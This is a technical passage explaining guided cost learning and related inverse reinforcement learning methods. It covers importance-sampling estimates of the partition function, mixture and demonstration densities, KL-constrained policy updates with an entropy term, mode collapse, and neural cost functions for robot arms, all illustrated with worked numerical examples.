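Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, examined which reward would result from guided cost learning with a very large number of demonstrations. Their expert maximizes average reward plus action entropy, as in the causal model. They point out that the formula without dynamics fits such an expert only when transitions are deterministic, so their result is about a modified method that includes the true transition probabilities and lets the reward depend on the time step.

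The modified model can exactly match the expert's trajectories. It does so when the learned reward for each action equals Q − V, up to a constant for each time step, where Q − V is the log probability that the expert takes that action. In RiskyPath with a trap of −3, the learned reward is −2.13 for the shortcut and −0.13 for the safe route. The goal and the trap receive the same learned reward, although their true rewards are 1 and −3.

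The goal and the trap must have equal values because the model multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its value. If the goal had a higher value, the model would predict that more than half of the shortcuts succeed, but in the demonstrations half do. More generally, the value function cannot vary with the state. This can be checked with the recursion. With log π(a|s) as the reward, the value at the last step is the logarithm of the summed action probabilities, or log 1 = 0, in every state. The recursion then averages zeros at each earlier step, so those values are also zero.

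The learned reward thus encodes the expert's policy. If someone repaired the shortcut so that it always reached the goal, the learned reward would still discourage taking it, and it would not discourage a new action that led straight to the trap. Cao and colleagues warn that the results may not generalize to agents with different transition probabilities. The true reward is one of many that fit perfectly when the dynamics are deterministic, but it generally does not fit perfectly when they are random. In this example, the true rewards would make the model predict shortcuts 34 percent of the time instead of 12 percent.

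Part of the ambiguity is independent of guided cost learning. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function, exactly one reward produces both. Observing the policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. The maximum-entropy formula sets these numbers to a constant, which they describe as a tacit assumption that the demonstrator is myopic, choosing each action for its immediate reward. In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, they fitted a reward that reproduced the expert's policy but was not the true reward. Adding a second policy, optimal for the same reward but with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, let them recover the true reward up to a constant.

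A perfect fit also requires a flexible reward. If the reward in RiskyPath depends only on where the run ends, the model gives the shortcut a probability of at least one third, whatever the values of the goal and the trap, so no such reward can explain an expert who always takes the safe route. The cost in the 2016 experiments was a learned function of the state plus a fixed penalty on torque, so it could not freely penalize a risky action either.

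### How large the error is for a robot arm

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges in a footnote that the formula assumes deterministic dynamics. It argues that the analysis is largely unchanged in the general case, because the state probabilities do not depend on θ and factor out of likelihood ratios. This is correct for the weights, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the optimism comes from the sum for Z, where D(τ) still multiplies a term that depends on θ.

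A better defense is that a robot arm is nearly deterministic, so the same torque in the same state gives almost the same motion. When V(s′) varies little between the possible outcomes of an action, the model overrates the action by about half the variance of V(s′). If noise gives the future cost a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is 0.005 per step, or 0.5 over 100 steps. With a standard deviation of 1, the error is 0.5 per step, or 50 over 100 steps. An error that is the same for every action in a state does not change which action the model rates highest.

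The error matters most when small physical differences can greatly increase the cost and some actions are riskier than others. For example, a peg may slide into the hole or catch on its edge, and a fast movement may crack a plate that a slow one would not. Doubling all costs doubles the differences in cost between actions but quadruples the variance, so the problem is worse when a very consistent expert causes the fit to produce large costs.

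Variation in the starting state can cause the same error even if the arm is perfectly predictable. For the pouring task, Finn and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations, each with the target cup in a different position. A model with a single Z for all positions gives extra probability to those where pouring has a low cost, as if the expert had chosen where to put the cup. A separate Z for each starting state would remove this bias. Their experiments did not vary the randomness in the dynamics, so we cannot tell how much the deterministic assumption lowered the success rates.

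## Where to draw the samples

The best distribution for estimating Z is the model p_θ. For any integral, the importance sampler with the lowest variance draws each point in proportion to the absolute value of the integrand. Here the integrand is exp(−c_θ(τ)), which is always positive, so normalizing it gives p_θ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this distribution is hard to obtain. Sampling from it requires already acting almost optimally under the current cost, and when the dynamics are random, no policy can reproduce it exactly.

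Shkurti points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)* that each gradient step changes the cost, so the best sampling distribution should change too. In the world of three trajectories, fitting the costs moved the model's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A sampler that kept the old probabilities would have an average squared weight ρ of 1.14 under the new model, so 100 draws would be worth 88. If a trajectory consisted of 50 such independent choices, ρ would be about 760, although about 13 draws would suffice by the KL criterion.

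When the model fits the expert perfectly, p_θ is the distribution that produced the demonstrations, which is a reason to sample near them. Until then, the model also assigns probability to trajectories the expert would avoid. Training has to raise the cost of these trajectories, and the gradient can do this only if the sampler draws them.

### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest policy for collecting samples is one that never changes. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward that is linear in known features of the trajectory, such as the number of steps spent off a racetrack. Their method starts from a baseline policy, whose trajectories have the distribution Q(τ). Among all distributions whose average features match the demonstrations to within a tolerance, it picks the one with the smallest KL divergence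 from Q (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence). The solution is

P(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ)),

f(τ) is the list of feature totals and θ·f(τ) is the reward. The tolerances act as a penalty on the size of each reward weight.

The samples may come from any policy π that can produce the relevant trajectories. Let U(τ) be the product of the baseline's action probabilities along the trajectory and π(τ) the same product for the sampling policy. Each sample then has the weight

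exp(θ·f(τ)) · U(τ)/π(τ),

and the method divides by the sum of the weights, as in guided cost learning. The dynamics cancel here too. If the baseline chooses uniformly among a fixed number of actions, U(τ) is the same for every trajectory of a given length, and the model is the maximum-entropy model with the dynamics factor D(τ). With any other baseline, the reward describes how the expert departs from that baseline.

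This method does not require a uniform sampling distribution, although Finn and colleagues describe its distribution as uniform. In two of its three tests, a racetrack and a gridworld, the sampling policy chose uniformly among the actions. But choosing actions uniformly does not make all trajectories equally likely. On the racetrack, an attempt to change a high speed succeeded only one time in five, so some outcomes were much rarer than others.

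Uniform sampling worked well in these small environments. Boularias and colleagues judged each reward by computing its optimal policy with the true transition probabilities, so they tested the reward itself, not a policy learned alongside it. With 10 demonstrations on a racetrack of 5,100 states, the resulting policies were nearly optimal. In a gridworld of 50 by 50 cells, the learned reward resembled the expert's after only 10 sampled trajectories. In a simulated ball-in-a-cup game with 290 features, policies optimized for the learned reward always caught the ball once the method used 1,000 samples.

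The estimate of Z could still have been inaccurate despite these results. Suppose an expert on a 40-step course finds two of the five actions equally good at each step and never uses the others. A uniform policy would produce such a trajectory about once in 8 × 10^15 attempts. The racetrack reward had just three features: reaching the finish line, leaving the track and a constant. A rough gradient is probably enough to learn that finishing is good and leaving the track is bad. A neural network reward has thousands of parameters to learn instead of three weights.

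### Path integral inverse reinforcement learning

The other early approach, named after path integral control, samples near the demonstrations. Path integral control finds good controls by averaging over noisy runs. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning better than small variations of itself. It learns a weighted sum of features by minimizing a convex function, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

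Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, applied the method to a probe that a user pushes between soft objects. The method generates trajectories around each demonstration, assumes that they are all worse than the demonstration, and looks for weights that separate the two groups. They point out that if neither the demonstrations nor the samples touch an object, the data contain no information about how sensitive it is. Their program therefore chooses the tasks that the user demonstrates so that the probe reaches every relevant object.

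Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, started with a similar set but did not keep it fixed. Their cost is linear in known features and includes a quadratic penalty on the controls, which must be larger for controls with less noise. For a finite set of trajectories, they give each one the probability

exp(−S(τ)/λ) / Σ exp(−S(τ_k)/λ),

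where S is the cost and λ is a constant that links the control penalty to the noise. The sum runs over the set, demonstrations included, and contains no density q. In a simulation of a point moving in a plane, they made 50 noisy variations of one demonstration. After each fit, they computed the best trajectory under the new cost, added it to the set and fitted again. The statement in Shkurti's slides that earlier papers used a fixed sampling distribution is therefore not quite right.

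| Method | Source of the samples | Cost or reward | Weight of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boularias and colleagues | Any fixed policy | Linear in features | exp(reward) · U(τ)/π(τ) |
| Kalakrishnan and colleagues | Variations of each demonstration | Linear in features | exp(−cost) |
| Aghasadeghi and Bretl | Variations of the demonstration, plus the best trajectory after each fit | Linear in features | exp(−cost/λ) |
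| Finn and colleagues | All controllers so far, plus the demonstrations | Neural network | exp(−cost) / average density |

A more recent comparison, in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025), suggests that the added trajectories matter. A simulated seven-joint arm had to reach a target between four boxes. An early version of Kalakrishnan's method, with a fixed set of 20 variations, learned a cost under which the arm mostly stood still. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method, whose set grew from 20 to 55, produced a trajectory whose true cost was 18 percent above the optimum. The paper's own method used 14 samples and came within 14 percent of the optimum. It takes all its samples from an optimal-control solver, which finds the best trajectory for the current cost.

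One of the solver's first trajectories went straight for the target and hit the boxes, because the cost did not yet penalize collisions. Small variations of a successful demonstration would not have included such a run. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the new method also checks each cost update by solving for its best trajectory and rejects updates that do not help. Unlike guided cost learning, the new method also needs a model of the dynamics. The learned costs worked well on the original task, but when Mehrdad and colleagues moved the boxes and the target, both successful methods produced trajectories with about twice the optimal cost.

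### Adding the demonstrations to the samples

Guided cost learning adds the demonstrations to the samples to keep the loss from falling forever. To see why this works, take a single demonstration d and M samples, and let z_j be one divided by the density of sample τ_j. The estimated loss is

L = c_θ(d) + log[(1/M) Σ z_j · exp(−c_θ(τ_j))].

If d is not among the samples, the first term can go to minus infinity while the second stays put.

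Now suppose that d is one of the M samples, with weight factor z_d. Every term in the sum is positive, so the sum is at least as large as the term for d:

(1/M) Σ z_j · exp(−c_θ(τ_j)) ≥ (z_d/M) · exp(−c_θ(d)).

Taking logarithms gives

log Ẑ ≥ log(z_d/M) − c_θ(d).

Adding c_θ(d) to both sides cancels the cost of the demonstration, and what remains is

L ≥ log(z_d/M).

The bound does not depend on θ, so no choice of cost can make the loss lower than it. If there are N demonstrations and all of them are among the samples, averaging the inequality over them shows that L is at least the average of log(z_i/M). If even one is missing, its cost can fall without limit, and each unit of reduction lowers the loss by 1/N. The algorithm therefore adds to the samples the same batch of demonstrations that it uses in the first term of the loss. The sum in Aghasadeghi and Bretl's formula already includes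 the demonstrations, so their loss is bounded too.

Minimizing a bounded loss can still push the cost to extremes. With one demonstration and one other sample whose weight factors are equal, the derivative of L with respect to the demonstration's cost is 1/(1 + exp(g)), where the gap g is the other sample's cost minus the demonstration's. The derivative is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Because it is never zero, gradient descent keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly. Stopping this requires something else, such as a penalty on irregular costs or a new sample near the demonstration.

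The demonstrations also reduce the variance. In their paper on generative adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues note that the estimate varies greatly if q misses trajectories with low cost. The demonstrations have low cost because the fit makes them cheap, so adding them fills that gap. Suppose half the samples are demonstrations from the expert's distribution p and half come from q. The density of the mixture is ½p + ½q, which is never less than ½p. Once the model matches the expert, the normalized weight is

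p / (½p + ½q) ≤ 2.

Then ρ is at most 2 and the effective sample size is at least about half the number of samples, however bad q is. This guarantee holds only at the end of learning and only if the density of the demonstrations is known. Earlier, the model may give high probability to trajectories that neither p nor q produces.

### Mixture weights

A robot cannot afford to throw away its old runs after each policy update. In the simulated tasks, guided cost learning collected five new trajectories per iteration, so after 20 iterations it had 100 trajectories from 20 different controllers. One could divide each sample by the density of the controller that produced it. Finn and colleagues instead divide all of them by the average density of all k controllers, which they call the fusion distribution:

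z_j = 1 / [(1/k) Σ q_κ(τ_j)], summed over the controllers q_1 to q_k,

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ z_j · exp(−c_θ(τ_j)).

If every controller supplies the same number of samples, the pooled samples have this average density. The density then cancels in the expected weight, leaving the integral of exp(−c_θ(τ)), which is Z. If the numbers differ, each controller's density should count in the average in proportion to its number of samples.

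The benefit is clearest when an early controller produces a good trajectory by chance. Suppose trajectories A, B and C again have costs 1, 2 and 4. An early controller picks them with probabilities 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70, and a later one picks them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

| Sample | Weight with its own controller's density | Weight with the average density |
|---|---|---|
| A from the early controller | 36.8 | 1.04 |
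| A from the later controller | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| B from either controller | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| C from the early controller | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| C from the later controller | 1.83 | 0.05 |

If each sample's weight uses only the density of the controller that drew it, a rare A from the early controller gets about 70 times the weight of an A from the later one, although the two trajectories are identical. Using the average density gives them equal weight. With 50 draws from each controller, this reduces the relative standard error of Ẑ from 50 percent to 5 percent.

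With k controllers, the average density is at least 1/k times the density under any one of them. A mixture weight is therefore at most k times the smallest weight that any single controller would have given the sample. It can become very large only if none of the controllers was likely to produce that trajectory. If one of ten controllers matches the model exactly, ρ is at most 10, so the other nine can waste samples but cannot ruin the estimate. The program must compute the density of every sample under every controller, but this extra computation takes little effort compared with running a robot.

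The argument that Ẑ is unbiased assumes that all the controllers are fixed in advance. In guided cost learning, each controller depends on earlier runs, and its density is then used in the weights of those same runs. So the estimate is not exactly unbiased, even before the demonstrations are added.

### A density for the demonstrations

The demonstrations need a density too, and nobody knows the density of a person guiding a robot's arm. Finn and colleagues assume that all demonstrations come from a single Gaussian distribution over trajectories and use their empirical mean and variance. The fitted Gaussian then joins the controllers in the average. (Their paper on generative adversarial networks allows any rough estimate, including the current model p_θ.)

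They tested the approximation on the simulated point mass, whose demonstrations came from four Gaussian distributions, so a single Gaussian was the wrong shape. Replacing the true density with the fitted one raised the KL divergence between the learned and true trajectory distributions from 230.66 to 272.71, an 18 percent increase, which they consider small. Because the point mass's movement is so simple, the test gives little evidence about how the approximation performs on long, high-dimensional movements.

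Small errors in a density add up over a trajectory, as errors in the sampler do. Suppose the peg-insertion arm's 700 torque values are independent and Gaussian, and the fit overestimates every standard deviation by 10 percent. The fitted density of a typical demonstration is then about 400 times too low. Where this density dominates the average, the demonstration's weight is about 400 times too high. This error is smaller if the controllers are also likely to produce the demonstrated movement, because their densities keep the denominator from becoming too small.

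An error in the density can also end up in the learned cost. Suppose the cost is flexible enough to make every sample except the demonstrations very expensive. The loss then approaches its lowest value when z_i · exp(−c_θ(τ_i)) is the same for all demonstrations. Since z_i is one divided by the assumed density, this means

c_θ(τ_i) = −log(assumed density of τ_i) + constant.

In this extreme case, the differences in cost between demonstrations come entirely from the density the programmer assumed. If users passed an obstacle on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, a single Gaussian would be centered on the obstacle. Among the demonstrations, those that passed closest to the obstacle would then receive the lowest cost.

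### The case for dropping the weights

The path integral methods avoid all these densities by leaving out the division by q. They can therefore use trajectories from an optimal-control solver, which have no useful density to divide by. Leaving out the division can also greatly reduce the variance. For example, if each of a model's 100 steps is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 1, and the sampler is a quarter as wide, the log of the correct weight has a standard deviation of 6.6, so a few samples dominate. Without the division, the standard deviation is 0.4, because the samples lie close together and have similar costs.

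Dropping the weights does not always reduce variance, though. If the sampler matches the model, which is the ideal case, the correct weights are all equal, and not dividing by the sampler's density raises the standard deviation of their logarithm from 0 to 7.1. The variance argument is therefore strongest when the sampler stays close to the demonstrations, and it fails when the sampler matches the model.

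Finn and colleagues object that the likelihood is then inconsistent. Since the cost describes only how the expert differs from the sampler, the fit converges to the wrong cost even with unlimited samples. For one Gaussian step, with an expert of standard deviation 1 and a sampler of standard deviation s, the unweighted fit gives

c(x) = (x²/2) · (1 − 1/s²) + constant.

The correct cost is x²/2. A maximum-entropy policy for the learned cost has a variance of 1.33 at s = 2 and 2.8 at s = 1.25, instead of 1. The point-mass test showed the same kind of error. At s = 1 the learned cost is flat. If the sampler is narrower than the expert, the learned cost changes sign and is lowest far from the demonstrations.

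How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cost. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson wanted weights that would make a planner prefer the demonstrated path to its neighbors, which doesn't require the cost to give the right probabilities. Path integral methods also start from noisy variations of the demonstrations, which usually spread more widely than the demonstrations, so the learned cost has the right sign. In relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the weights of samples from the baseline policy correctly omit the density, because U(τ)/π(τ) is 1. The reward is then meant to be combined with that baseline, so optimizing the reward alone solves a different problem.

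This compromise works less well in guided cost learning because the sampler keeps improving. An unweighted fit relies on differences between the expert's trajectories and the controller's, and these shrink as the controller comes to resemble the expert. If the controller matched the expert perfectly, the fitted cost would be the same for every trajectory.

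## Training a policy to supply the samples

Guided cost learning updates the cost and the controller in turn. Finn and colleagues describe the procedure as two algorithms, one inside the other. The outer one starts with a controller that either acts randomly or roughly follows the average demonstration. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the controller on the robot and record the trajectories (five per round in the simulated tasks).
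2. Add them to a pool that holds every earlier run.
3. Update the cost, using the whole pool.
4. Improve the controller by one limited step against the new cost.

The inner algorithm carries out step 3 by stochastic gradient descent, again in four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of trajectories from the pool.
2. Add the demonstrations to the second batch, which keeps the loss from falling forever.
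3. Estimate the gradient from the demonstrations and the enlarged batch.
4. Move θ a small step against the gradient.

Both algorithms run for a preset number of rounds without testing for convergence. They return the controller from the last policy step, so the final cost function was learned without any samples from that controller.

Random batches are more of a problem here than in most neural network training, where the loss is usually a sum over examples and the gradient from a batch equals the full gradient on average. Finn and colleagues found that stochastic gradients still worked, but they point out that the partition function does not split into such a sum. As a result, the bias of the self-normalized weights depends on the size of the batch, not the size of the pool. If each batch contains 10 trajectories, a pool of 100 still gives the bias of a 10-trajectory estimate, and averaging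 over many batches does not remove it.

### One policy step instead of a full solution

Older methods nested the loops the other way round, solving a full control problem at each step of cost learning. Suppose a controller needs 100 runs to adapt fully to a fixed cost, and learning the cost takes 1,000 gradient steps. Solving the control problem after each step would take 100,000 runs, or almost six days of motion at five seconds a run. In guided cost learning, the gradient steps reuse stored trajectories, so 20 rounds of five runs take about eight minutes of motion, however many gradient steps each round includes.

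Gleave and Toyer explain that the policy doesn't have to be optimal, because the importance weights correct for the difference between the policy and the model. A few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can therefore be enough. How far the policy can lag behind depends on how unequal the weights become.

### The policy optimizer

The policy step comes from Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*. Their controller draws the action u_t from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state x_t:

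u_t ~ N(K_t x_t + k_t, C_t).

Each time step has its own feedback matrix K_t, offset k_t and covariance C_t. With 100 time steps, this allows complicated movements, but only near one average trajectory.

An update begins by fitting the dynamics. For each time step, a linear regression predicts the next state from the current state and action, and models the leftover error as Gaussian noise. The simulated peg-insertion arm has 26 state dimensions and seven torques, so with a constant term the regression has 34 coefficients per predicted number, but five runs provide only five data points per time step. Levine and Abbeel therefore give each regression a prior, a rough global model made of a mixture of Gaussians fitted to transitions from all time steps and several earlier rounds. They report that the prior reduced the number of runs per round by a factor of four to eight, to well below the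 dimension of the state.

A linear model can still approximate the dynamics of a peg striking a table, even though they change abruptly at contact. The regression averages the behavior on the two sides of the contact, weighted by how often the runs visited each. In effect, it replaces an abrupt, deterministic change with a smooth, noisy one.

With linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation of the cost, a standard method called the linear-quadratic regulator finds the best controller exactly. It works backward from the last time step and computes

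Q(x, u) = cost of action u in state x + average lowest remaining cost afterward.

Here Q is a cost, so lower is better. Since Q is quadratic in u, the best action is a linear function of the state. Levine and Abbeel set the covariance C_t to the inverse of Q's curvature in u. Suppose one step remains, action u moves a cart from x to x + u, and the cost is ½u² + ½(x + u)². The best action is −x/2, the curvature is 2 and the variance is ½. If the second term, which penalizes missing the origin, is multiplied by 100, the curvature rises to 101 and the variance falls to about 0.01, so the controller's actions vary less when errors add more to the cost.

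The new controller could move the arm far from the states where the linear model is accurate. Levine and Abbeel therefore solve

minimize E_q[c_θ(τ)] subject to KL(q||q̂) ≤ ε,

where E_q is the average under the new controller's trajectory distribution q, and q̂ is the previous controller's distribution. The appendix to *Guided Cost Learning* prints "max" instead of "min" in this problem. Taken literally, that would ask for the worst controller within reach. It is a misprint, since Levine and Abbeel minimize the cost, as does the main text of the 2016 paper.

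Guided cost learning solves the constrained problem by adding η · (KL(q||q̂) − ε) to the expected cost, where the multiplier η sets how heavily change is penalized. The old and new controllers share fitted dynamics, which cancel in the KL divergence, leaving an ordinary regulator problem with the altered cost c_θ/η − log q̂(u|x) and a bonus for entropy. The program solves this problem, raises η if the controller moved too far or lowers it if the controller could have moved further, and solves it again. If the cost has negative curvature at some time step, so that the regulator would produce a negative variance, the program raises η until the curvature of the −log q̂ term outweighs it.

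### Choosing the step size while the cost changes

Guided cost learning takes its rule for ε from Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*. They assume that the predicted improvement grows in proportion to ε, while the loss from errors in the linear model grows with ε². The best step size for the previous round would then have been

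ε′ = ½ε · (predicted improvement) / (predicted improvement − actual improvement),

and the program uses ε′ for the next round. If the model predicted that the cost would fall from 10 to 6 and it fell to 8, ε stays the same. A fall to 7 doubles ε, and no improvement at all halves it.

The rule assumes a fixed cost. If the cost update between two rounds adds 5 to the cost of every trajectory, no probability in the maximum-entropy model changes. But the controller that reached a cost of 8 now appears to have reached 13, and the rule cuts ε to 0.29 of its value even though the controller's motion is the same. Finn and colleagues avoid this by measuring both improvements with the preceding cost, which is the one the policy step used. They add that limiting each step also keeps the controller from overfitting to poor early estimates of the cost.

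### The entropy term

Repeated policy steps that minimize expected cost alone eventually remove the controller's randomness. For a fixed multiplier η and deterministic dynamics, the solution of one step is

q(τ) ∝ q̂(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ)/η).

Each update multiplies the distribution by another factor of exp(−c_θ/η), concentrating it further on the lowest-cost trajectory. This suited Levine and Abbeel, whose goal was the lowest expected cost, but a distribution used for importance sampling has to stay broad.

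Guided cost learning therefore minimizes the expected cost minus the entropy H(q). The reason follows from writing out the KL divergence between the sampler and the model, whose log density is −c_θ(τ) − log Z:

KL(q||p_θ) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p_θ(τ)]

= E_q[log q(τ)] + E_q[c_θ(τ)] + log Z

= E_q[c_θ(τ)] − H(q) + log Z.

The last term does not depend on q. Minimizing expected cost minus entropy is therefore the same as minimizing KL(q||p_θ), even though nobody knows Z. With this objective, one limited step gives

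q(τ) ∝ [q̂(τ)^η · exp(−c_θ(τ))]^(1/(1+η)),

and repeated steps settle at q ∝ exp(−c_θ), which is the model. The table compares the two objectives for one Gaussian number with cost x²/2, a correct variance of 1, a starting variance of 4 and η held at 1. (In practice, η changes from step to step.)

| Policy steps | Variance, cost only | Variance, cost minus entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
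| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

### Does this minimize the variance of the estimate?

In their paper on generative adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues state that guided cost learning optimizes q to minimize the variance of the importance sampling estimate by minimizing KL(q||p_θ). If the controller can match the model exactly, the two goals have the same solution, q = p_θ, where both the divergence and the variance are zero. The goals also nearly agree close to that solution, because both directions of the KL divergence are about half the chi-square divergence that determines the variance.

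The average of log w under q is log Z − KL(q||p_θ). When the estimate uses a single trajectory, log Ẑ is therefore too low on average by exactly KL(q||p_θ), so training the policy to reduce this divergence also reduces the bias. In the world with three trajectories, the uniform sampler gave an average log Ẑ of −1.23, which is below the true value of −0.65 by KL(q||p_θ) = 0.58.

Away from the solution, however, improving the policy's training objective does not always make it a better sampler for estimating Z. Training minimizes KL(q||p_θ), but Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the number of samples needed depends on KL(p_θ||q). For a single Gaussian target, a sampler a quarter as wide as the target has KL(q||p_θ) = 0.92, and one four times as wide has 6.11. The narrow sampler therefore scores far better on the training objective, although it needs about 450 samples to estimate Z and the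 wide one needs only two or three.

KL(q||p_θ) averages over the sampler's own trajectories, so it penalizes a controller heavily for visiting high-cost trajectories but only weakly for missing low-cost ones. KL(p_θ||q) averages over the model's trajectories and becomes infinite if the sampler never produces some that have positive probability under the model.

### A sampler that misses half of the model

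Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the current cost makes both routes equally likely. The controller reproduces the left-hand half of the model perfectly and never goes right. On the left, its density is exactly twice the model's, so

KL(q||p_θ) = E_q[log 2] = 0.69.

Every sample then has the weight w = Z · p_θ/q = Z/2. The weights are all equal, so the effective sample size equals the number of samples, its highest possible value. But the estimate of Z is the average weight, so it is half the true value however many samples the robot collects.

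A controller that sometimes goes right can in principle correct the error. The table shows how often it must do so.

| Share of runs on the right | KL that policy training minimizes | KL in the sample-size theorem | Average squared weight ρ | Chance that 100 runs all go left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| 1/10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 2.8 | 0.003% |
| 1/100 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 25 | 37% |
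| 1/1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 250,000 | 99.99% |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The policy's training objective hardly changes across the last three rows. Going from no runs on the right to one in 100 improves it by only 0.06, while changing the cost of each of 100 time steps by 0.001 moves it by 0.1. In the fourth row, exp(6.21) is about 500, which is too low an estimate of the runs needed. The theorem behind it requires log g to stay near its average, but here log g has two widely separated values. A separate theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis, for estimating the share of one region, gives about a million runs, as expected.

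Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves the general version. If a sampler matches the target exactly on some region and never samples outside it, the effective sample size equals the number of samples drawn, and the expected value of the estimate is Z times the region's share of the target. An approximate match is almost as misleading. In 16 dimensions, a sampler that covered one of eight Gaussian components had an effective sample size of 98 to nearly 100 percent of the number drawn, while missing 87 percent of the target. Neural samplers that Xu trained by minimizing KL(q||p) reached two of the eight components and had effective sample sizes of 91 to 97 percent, while missing 78 to 87 percent of the target. The effective sample size falls when a sampler reaches every component but in the wrong proportions, because the weights then differ between components.

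In *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) measured the resulting error in Z, using the same weighted average to estimate the partition function of a field on a grid. Under some conditions, the field has two separate groups of likely configurations. Samplers trained by minimizing KL(q||p) tended to miss one of these groups and gave biased values of the free energy, which is proportional to −log Z. Minimizing KL(p||q) instead made missing a group much less likely, but it requires samples from the target p.

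Xu and Nicoli and colleagues studied samplers for a fixed target, not cost learning. The claim that guided cost learning can fail in the same way is an inference from their results and the formulas above, since none of the 2016 experiments measured whether the controller had missed part of the model. The inference is plausible because each controller has a single Gaussian distribution around one average trajectory, which cannot match a model with two groups of low-cost trajectories. Shkurti's slides describe that distribution as close to the ideal sampler for a given cost, which is a fair description when the model has only one such group.

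### Good behavior and good estimates can conflict

Suppose the left and right routes are Gaussians centered at −5 and +5, each with standard deviation 1. One controller stays on the right. Another spreads over both routes with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.1, the single Gaussian that minimizes KL(p_θ||q).

| Controller | KL that policy training minimizes | Runs needed to estimate Z |
|---|---|---|
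| One route only | 0.69 | about 10^21 |
| Spread over both routes | 3.7 | about 3 |

The broad controller is much better for estimating Z, but it would often drive the arm into the obstacle. Policy training yields the other controller, which suits a robot that has to carry out the task. Finn and colleagues defend this behavior in their paper on generative adversarial networks. They argue that a generator with limited flexibility should produce realistic samples from some modes (groups of likely outcomes) rather than cover all of them and put much of its probability on poor results in between.

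Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing the sampler by minimizing KL(p_θ||q). A program could attempt this by fitting a new controller to the weighted samples, but those samples contain no information about a route that no run has taken. The demonstrations in the sample set can supply that information only if they include both routes.

Demonstrations can also help detect modes that the sampler misses. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) distinguishes two ways to compute the effective sample size. The first uses the sampler's own draws and is insensitive to missing modes. The second uses draws from the target and does reveal missing modes, since it equals one divided by the average normalized weight over those draws. Demonstrations could serve as target draws once the model is close to the expert.

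Neither remedy works for a route that the expert avoids but to which the cost function wrongly assigns a low cost. Suppose all demonstrations pass on the left, while the current cost is equally low on the right. The exact gradient would raise the cost on the right. If every controller also goes left, the estimated gradient contains no trajectory from the right, so any change in the cost there is a side effect of fitting the left. The finished controller still imitates the expert correctly, but a new policy trained on the same cost from another starting position may go right.

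### The point-mass test

Finn and colleagues tested the entropy term on the same simulated point mass they had used to test the importance weights. The demonstrations came from four known distributions, each of which brings the mass to the origin from a different starting position. Without the weights, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but varied too much. Without the entropy term, the mean was again about right, but the variance fell to zero, as expected from the update formula.

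An estimate can therefore fail even when the average behavior is correct. A controller with almost no variance still brings the mass to the origin, but it is nearly useless as a sampler because KL(p_θ||q) grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

Finn and colleagues report a KL divergence of 230.66 between the full method's trajectories and the true ones, or about 2.3 per time step. This is hard to interpret because they do not say in which direction they measured it. If each step were a single Gaussian variable and the only error were that the learned distribution was too narrow, its standard deviation would be 6 percent of the true one with the divergence averaged over the learned trajectories, or 36 percent with it averaged over the true ones.

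The test suggests that the weights and the entropy term are both needed, since removing either visibly distorted the variance. It is also the most favorable case for the policy optimizer. The true distribution from each starting position is linear-Gaussian, so a controller of the right form can match it exactly, and there is no second mode for the controller to miss.

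## Neural cost functions and the robot experiments

A quadratic cost is flexible enough for the point mass. Steering an arm around obstacles or pouring almonds into a cup requires a more flexible function, and earlier methods got that flexibility from features that an engineer designed for the task. One table-tennis study cited in the paper used the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow as a feature. Finn and colleagues wanted to avoid designing features by hand, so they used a neural network to learn the cost from the robot's raw state. They then had to fit thousands of parameters to a few dozen demonstrations.

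### A quadratic cost on learned features

The cost of one time step, with state x_t and motor torques u_t, is

c_θ(x_t, u_t) = ‖A·y_t + b‖² + w_u·‖u_t‖², where y_t = f_θ(x_t).

The neural network f_θ turns the state into a list of features y_t. The matrix A and the vector b combine these features linearly, and the double bars with the exponent mean that the entries of the result are squared and summed. The last term penalizes large torques. Its weight w_u is fixed, so training adjusts only A, b and the network.

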